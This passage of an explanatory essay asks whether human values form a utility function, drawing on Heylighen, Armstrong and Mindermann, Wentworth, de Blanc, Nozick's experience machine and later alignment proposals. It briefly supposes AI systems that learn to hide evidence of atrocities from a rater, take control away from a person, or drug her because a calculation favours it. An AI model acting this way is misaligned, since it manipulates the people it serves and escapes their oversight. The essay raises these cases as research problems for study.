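The grove exceeds her risk limit, so she prefers the river. A coin toss between the grove and camp averages 5 figs with a 1% risk, which is within her limit, while a coin toss between the river and camp averages only 1.5 figs. She therefore prefers the toss with the grove, although independence requires her to prefer the toss with the river. She also prefers the toss between the grove and camp to going to any of the three places for certain, which no expected reward can explain.

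An animal probably would not have such a goal. When the coin comes up for the grove, the forager faces the same 2% risk she would have refused without the toss. If each percentage point of risk lowered her fitness as much as 4 figs raised it, the grove would be worth 10 − 8 = 2, camp 0 and the river 3 − 4 = −1, so she would do best to go to the grove every time. A lethal limit on temperature needs no separate goal either, since a utility function can give death a very low number.

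Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that different dopamine neurons respond to different features of a reward, and simulations in which agents with several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with one reward. Both findings suggest that a brain benefits from keeping its drives separate while it learns. Such a brain's choices could still fit one utility function.

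### Heylighen's argument about computation

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that a realistic utility function is physically impossible to compute. He describes animals as relying on many "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The selectors evolved at different times and respond to different situations, and Heylighen thinks nobody could reduce them to one function that gives the value of every outcome.

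Heylighen's main reason is the number of possibilities. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, so there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to consider, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Ordinary life has far more possibilities than chess, so an animal that tried to evaluate them all would never act. Heylighen uses the argument mainly against the fear that an advanced AI system would pursue a single goal, such as making paperclips, regardless of the harm to people.

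The chess example also shows a weakness in the argument. A player who only wants to win has a very simple utility function: 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. But nobody can use brute force to compute the move that maximises its expected value. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require anyone to compute either the function or the move.

Some of Heylighen's examples of inconsistency are also easy to represent with a utility function. He notes that people eat freely when hungry and remember their diets when less hungry, and that the crack of a twig can make someone stop approaching and flee. A utility function can take account of such changes in a person's state or information.

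Heylighen's argument is stronger against the claim that animals find the best action. If the forager can't search through all the consequences of her choices, she will sometimes miss a better option, and her behaviour won't maximise any simple function of food, safety or offspring. An observer could still construct a function that fits everything she does. But it would have to include her shortcuts, such as rejecting a nutritious berry because it is bitter, and it would be about as complicated as the selectors he describes.

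## Which utility function would count as the person's own

A utility function that fits everything a person does may describe her habits and mistakes as well as what she wants. Suppose a distant descendant of the forager lives in a city. A café offers her tea with a calorie-free sweetener, her doctor offers contraception, and a drug company offers a harmless pill that would keep her content for life, whatever happened to her or anyone else.

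At least five functions could count as the person's own: fitness, the reward signal in her brain, the pleasure she feels, the goals she has learned, and the preferences she would endorse if she knew the facts and thought carefully.

| If she really wants | Sweetener | Contraception | Contentment pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Only if less sugar helps her leave descendants | Only to time births better | No, if she would stop looking after her children |
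| The reward signal | Yes, if the taste sets it off | Yes, if a baby would lower it overall | Only if the pill raises it |
| Felt pleasure | Yes, if it tastes as good as sugar | Yes, if she would enjoy life less with a baby | Yes, unless she would be happier without it |
| Her learned goals | Yes, if she wants the taste and not the energy | Yes, if she doesn't want a child now | No, if she wants her friends to be well, not just to feel that they are |
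| What she would endorse | Yes, if she still wants it once she knows what it is | Yes, if she still wants to wait after thinking about it | Depends on whether she thinks before or after taking it |

Fitness is the easiest candidate to rule out. If someone uses contraception because she wants two children and not six, few people would say she is mistaken about her own wishes. The reward signal is also a poor candidate, since reward can teach a person to want something without itself being what she wants. Felt pleasure fits the sweetener example well, but many people would refuse the pleasure pill.

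These verdicts rely on what she would say about each candidate if asked, which favours the last candidate from the start. That candidate has its own problem, because her answer may depend on how she reaches it. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The pill is an extreme case, since she might reject it today, take it by accident tomorrow, and be content with the result.

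### The cake and the regret

We might hope to identify the right function by watching what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this can't work without further assumptions. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into actions. The planner contains all her reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only her policy π, meaning what she does in each situation, and looks for a pair that satisfies

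*p*(*R*) = π

Every reward function satisfies this equation when paired with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose she eats a slice of cake and then says she regrets it. Leaving the cake and saying nothing each have a reward of 0.

| How she chooses | Reward for eating | Reward for saying she regrets it | Interpretation |
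|---|---:|---:|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 1 | She wanted the cake and likes complaining |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | −1 | She wanted neither and does the opposite of what she wants |
| Ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing and acts automatically |
| Takes any cake within reach, otherwise picks the highest reward | −1 | 1 | She wanted to resist, and her regret is sincere |
| Takes any cake within reach, otherwise picks the lowest reward | 1 | −1 | She wanted the cake and didn't want to say she regretted it |

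The last row would still fit her behavior if she started taking a longer way home to avoid the bakery. It reverses both the sign of every reward and how the planner uses rewards, so the two changes cancel out in every situation. Most people would choose the interpretation in which she wanted to resist, and the detour would make them even surer. But watching her for longer can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

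Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help decide between the last two rows. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reversing both parts adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

The first three rows are likely to be simpler than either. Any program for a matching pair also gives her behaviour, because we can apply the planner to the reward. So no such program can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour, and the programs for the first three rows are barely longer than that. The first row, for example, adds only a rule that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.

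A sensible explanation has to specify how much each bias affects her. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To explain what these people wanted, we would have to separate the bias from the taste in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this requires a good deal of information beyond the behaviour itself. Their argument is mostly qualitative and assumes a reasonable programming language. But even if the conjecture is wrong, the reversed pair shows that simplicity fails.

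Some ambiguity remains even when a person chooses without systematic mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an expert's behaviour determines her rewards only up to a term that depends on her situation. An observer can assign any number Φ to each situation and add γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation) to every reward, where γ is the discount factor. Let Φ be 10 inside the bakery and 0 elsewhere, and let γ be 0.9. She then gets an extra 9 for walking in and loses 10 for walking out one step later. Discounted to the moment she walks in, that loss is 9, which cancels the gain, so her choices stay the same. This problem is milder than the reversed pair because it doesn't turn her best plan into her worst.

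Her beliefs are also unknown. If she orders the sweetener, she may like the taste or wrongly think it will give her energy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers can sometimes infer beliefs more easily by treating the reward as known, for example by assuming that a player serving in a match wants to win. She may also still be learning what she likes. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), an observer who knows only that a learner's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero can identify her favourite action in each situation but not how she ranks the others.

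### Shared assumptions and knowledge of the brain

People still judge one another's wishes constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One might be that someone who complains about her own action usually means it. Such assumptions vary somewhat. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. But people who disagree about how weak-willed the woman is can still agree that she doesn't pursue the opposite of everything she wants.

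*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people act on their wishes from cases where researchers already know those wishes. For example, a driver almost certainly wants to avoid obstacles, so the obstacles she hits reveal something about her skill. Researchers could then use what they learn to interpret behavior whose goal is unknown. The method depends on people making similar mistakes in both kinds of case, but giving in to cake may have little in common with driving badly.

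Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Someone might eat cake from habit because planning every snack would take too much effort. The same assumption counts against the reversed planner, since a person who always chose the worst option would spend effort identifying it and gain nothing.

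Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered treating biases as rational responses to ancestral environments. They objected that this would be very hard in practice and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection is a good one against using fitness as the goal, but it is weaker against the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which assumes only that a person uses their limited abilities sensibly to pursue their own goals.

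Knowledge of the brain could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. Both explain the call, although the two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, we could tell which she wanted. We would first have to know what the relevant states in her brain represented.

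Researchers know more about simple drives than about a wish to lose at poker. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) proposes using the values mammals share as a framework for working out human values. If sugar activates similar circuits in many mammals and reinforces whatever they did to get it, it's hard to believe that the woman secretly hates sweetness. But this doesn't tell us whether she wanted to resist the cake, because the same circuits would make it attractive either way.

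### When the world contains something different

Even a complete list of what the forager values may use concepts that fit the world badly. John Wentworth, who proposed the committee model of preferences, discusses this problem in *The Pointers Problem*. People's values are about things in their own models of the world, but people want those values satisfied in reality. His example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Similarly, the forager might leave figs on her grandmother's grave to please her grandmother's spirit. She wants the spirit to be pleased, not just to believe that it is. If there are no spirits, it is unclear what would satisfy her desire.

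The spirit is an extreme case of what Wentworth calls a latent variable, something a person infers rather than observes. A friend's happiness is also a latent variable, since the woman sees only the friend's smile. She may also care about strangers whose lives she will never affect, and none of her choices could reveal this. Wentworth points out that her behaviour would therefore leave her values uncertain even if she reasoned perfectly.

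He also explains how an AI system could go wrong by learning from her judgements. Suppose it shows her pictures of possible futures and asks her to rank them, and she gives a low rank to any future whose pictures show mass graves. The system might conclude that she wants killings kept out of the news, because it has learned what affects her estimate of a future rather than what makes the future good. A system that relied entirely on her world-model would share her mistakes. If it used a better model, some of the things she valued might not appear in it.

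Wentworth thinks some concepts avoid this problem. "Tree" corresponds to a pattern that is useful for prediction, so even an alien could find it. The sweetener is a harder case. The forager could treat "sweet food" as one thing, because almost everything sweet she ate contained sugar. Her descendant knows that food can taste sweet without containing sugar, and the old desire for sweet food doesn't settle whether she should want the taste or the sugar.

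de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls such a situation an ontological crisis. An agent has one when it replaces its model of the world and its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. For instance, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or clearly defined objects, it has to decide what its goal now refers to.

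De Blanc tested a possible solution on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the one at the right end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five cells. De Blanc's program searches for a translation between the four-cell and five-cell models that makes their predictions about movement and sight agree as closely as possible. If *U* is the old utility function and φ translates new cells into old ones, the new utility of a cell *s* is the average value of *U*(φ(*s*)).

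In the best of ten runs, the translation was:

| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the old cell 2, the new cell 2 would get a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, although nothing in the agent's original goal implies that the middle cell is half as good.

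The same thing could happen with sweetness. A translation might give the sweetener half the value of sugar, while the woman might care only about the taste. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also notes that people face such crises too, and suggests studying how they reinterpret their values. That would be useful here, though it might show that when a concept breaks down, people make a new choice rather than discover what they had wanted all along.

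### Pleasure and the things that produce it

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of whether people want anything besides good experiences. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagines a machine that could make someone feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. If pleasure were all she wanted, she should plug in for life.

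Most people say they wouldn't plug into Nozick's experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants were against plugging in when the philosopher Dan Weijers gave them Nozick's original scenario, as were 71% in a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven that used a shorter version. These results may be weaker evidence against felt pleasure as the woman's utility function than they seem, because people might refuse out of fear that the machine would break or because they dislike large changes.

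The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story to test this. He asked people to imagine learning that their lives had been simulated and being offered the chance to unplug. If they cared most about contact with reality, they should want to leave. He found that people were reluctant to give up the life they knew, whether it was real or not. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends this explanation and adds that many people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

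Weijers rewrote the original story to ask what a stranger called Boris should do, remove the advantage of staying with a familiar life, and cut irrelevant details. Each change moved the answers by 12 to 16 percentage points. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5% of the 82 people who read the final version said Boris should choose the machine. With so few people, this is compatible with an even split. It still differs greatly from the answers to Nozick's version, so the usual refusal isn't a clean measure of how much people value reality.

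Reluctance to change might be a bias, but it might also reflect what people want. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships. A woman would lose her friends whether she unplugged from a simulated life or left her real life to plug in. Her refusal to switch is consistent with both a bias towards the familiar, which in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms belongs to her planner, and attachment to her friends, which belongs to her reward function.

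Some people would refuse to enter the experience machine themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* mentions this result and presents evidence that professional philosophers are also susceptible to such biases. The difference could come from a bias, or from people caring more about their own friends than about a stranger's.

Many philosophers think the experience machine is a problem for hedonism but not for desire theories of well-being, since people want real friends and achievements. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions this. The contentment pill suggests one difficulty, because if it also removed every desire that the life of the person taking it failed to satisfy, a simple desire theory would count that person as doing perfectly well.

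Armstrong and Mindermann offer a way to describe what such a pill does. Suppose the woman takes it, stops seeing her friends and says she has never been happier. The pill may have given her a different reward function, which she now pursues rationally. Or she may still have her old reward function, but the pill has overridden it. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where her behaviour scores poorly on her own reward function.

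This definition captures what seems wrong with the pill, but it requires us to already know her reward function. It also has no neutral starting point, so failing to cure someone of ordinary irrationality counts as overriding her too. An AI system that served her reward function as well as possible would therefore take control away from her.

Uncertainty can make this worse. Suppose an AI system assigns a 99% probability to her old reward function and 1% to a new one that a drug would make very easy to satisfy. Without the drug, her life is worth 10 by either function. With it, her life is worth 9.9 by the old function and 100 by the new one. The expected value of her life with the drug is 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.8, which is more than 10, so the system would give it to her.

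### Two ways to go beyond behaviour

In 2019, Armstrong set out a programme for constructing a person's utility function from the preferences in her own thinking. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a way for an AI system to do most of the inference once people have built in the right assumptions. Armstrong's main assumption is that preferences exist in the mental models people use to compare situations that differ in one respect, as in "I'd rather be rich than poor". He acknowledges that this is a choice about what to count as a preference, which observation could not settle.

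The system would identify many of these partial preferences, correct those that rest on factual mistakes, give each a weight and add them up. Suppose the woman's desire for something sweet has a weight of 3 and her desire to protect her teeth has a weight of 2. Cake satisfies the first and frustrates the second, so it scores 3 − 2 = 1, and she should eat it. But she may also have a preference about her preferences, such as a wish to care less about sweets. If that wish halves the weight on sweetness, cake scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Tea with sweetener, which is sweet and doesn't harm her teeth, still scores 1.5.

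Armstrong knows that human preferences don't naturally form a utility function, but he wants to produce one because he thinks it would be more stable in an agent that can change itself and easier to transfer to new situations. To avoid creating preferences by asking about them, he would use only short hypothetical questions that stay close to a person's normal state of mind. He would also give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may break down.

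*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. The exercise suggested that there might be a cleaner way to combine such preferences. Extending a preference beyond familiar cases is harder. The woman may want no creature to suffer but not know whether a particular machine can suffer, and averaging her other preferences won't settle the question. She might also reject any utility function that a machine told her was hers. Armstrong treats this reaction as an unsolved problem because her wish to reject the function is itself one of her preferences.

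Heylighen doubts that any utility function could capture people's values, and adds that those values are mostly implicit. This is a serious problem for a method that relies on questions, because people can't report values they aren't aware of. Armstrong's programme allows for some unconscious preferences, but finding them would require a much better understanding of the brain.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as health, beauty and honesty. Suppose the woman always orders tea without sugar. If she wants to protect her teeth, she will probably accept the sweetener. If she has given up sweet things for a religious fast, she will probably refuse it. Her preference for plain tea over sugared tea is the same in both cases, so we need to know her reason to predict whether she will accept the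 sweetener.

They propose a model in which a person evaluates the options by each value separately, then tries to weigh the values against one another, and then decides. The weighing can depend on the context, and it can fail. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone torn between the two may have incomplete preferences, which this model allows but a single utility function doesn't.

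The model describes ordinary deliberation better than a bare ranking does, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices alone may reveal too little about a person's values. They suggest that language models could help by learning how people use words like "helpful". The model would also predict little if it needed a separate way of weighing values for every context, as is true of a utility function that only records behaviour.

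*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) develops a similar approach called thick models of value. It argues that theories based on preferences mix values with other influences on choice, and so can mistake an addiction for what a person authentically wants. It acknowledges that its alternative is mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

Although their conclusions differ, both programmes look for something behind behaviour, and both need assumptions about which parts of a person's thinking matter. They would probably give the woman similar advice about the sweetener and contraception, where she has clear reasons and some experience. They would differ on the pill. Armstrong's method would give less weight to her reactions to such an unfamiliar offer, but it would still have to assign the pill a number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could conclude that she has no settled preference between lifelong contentment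 and the life she has now.
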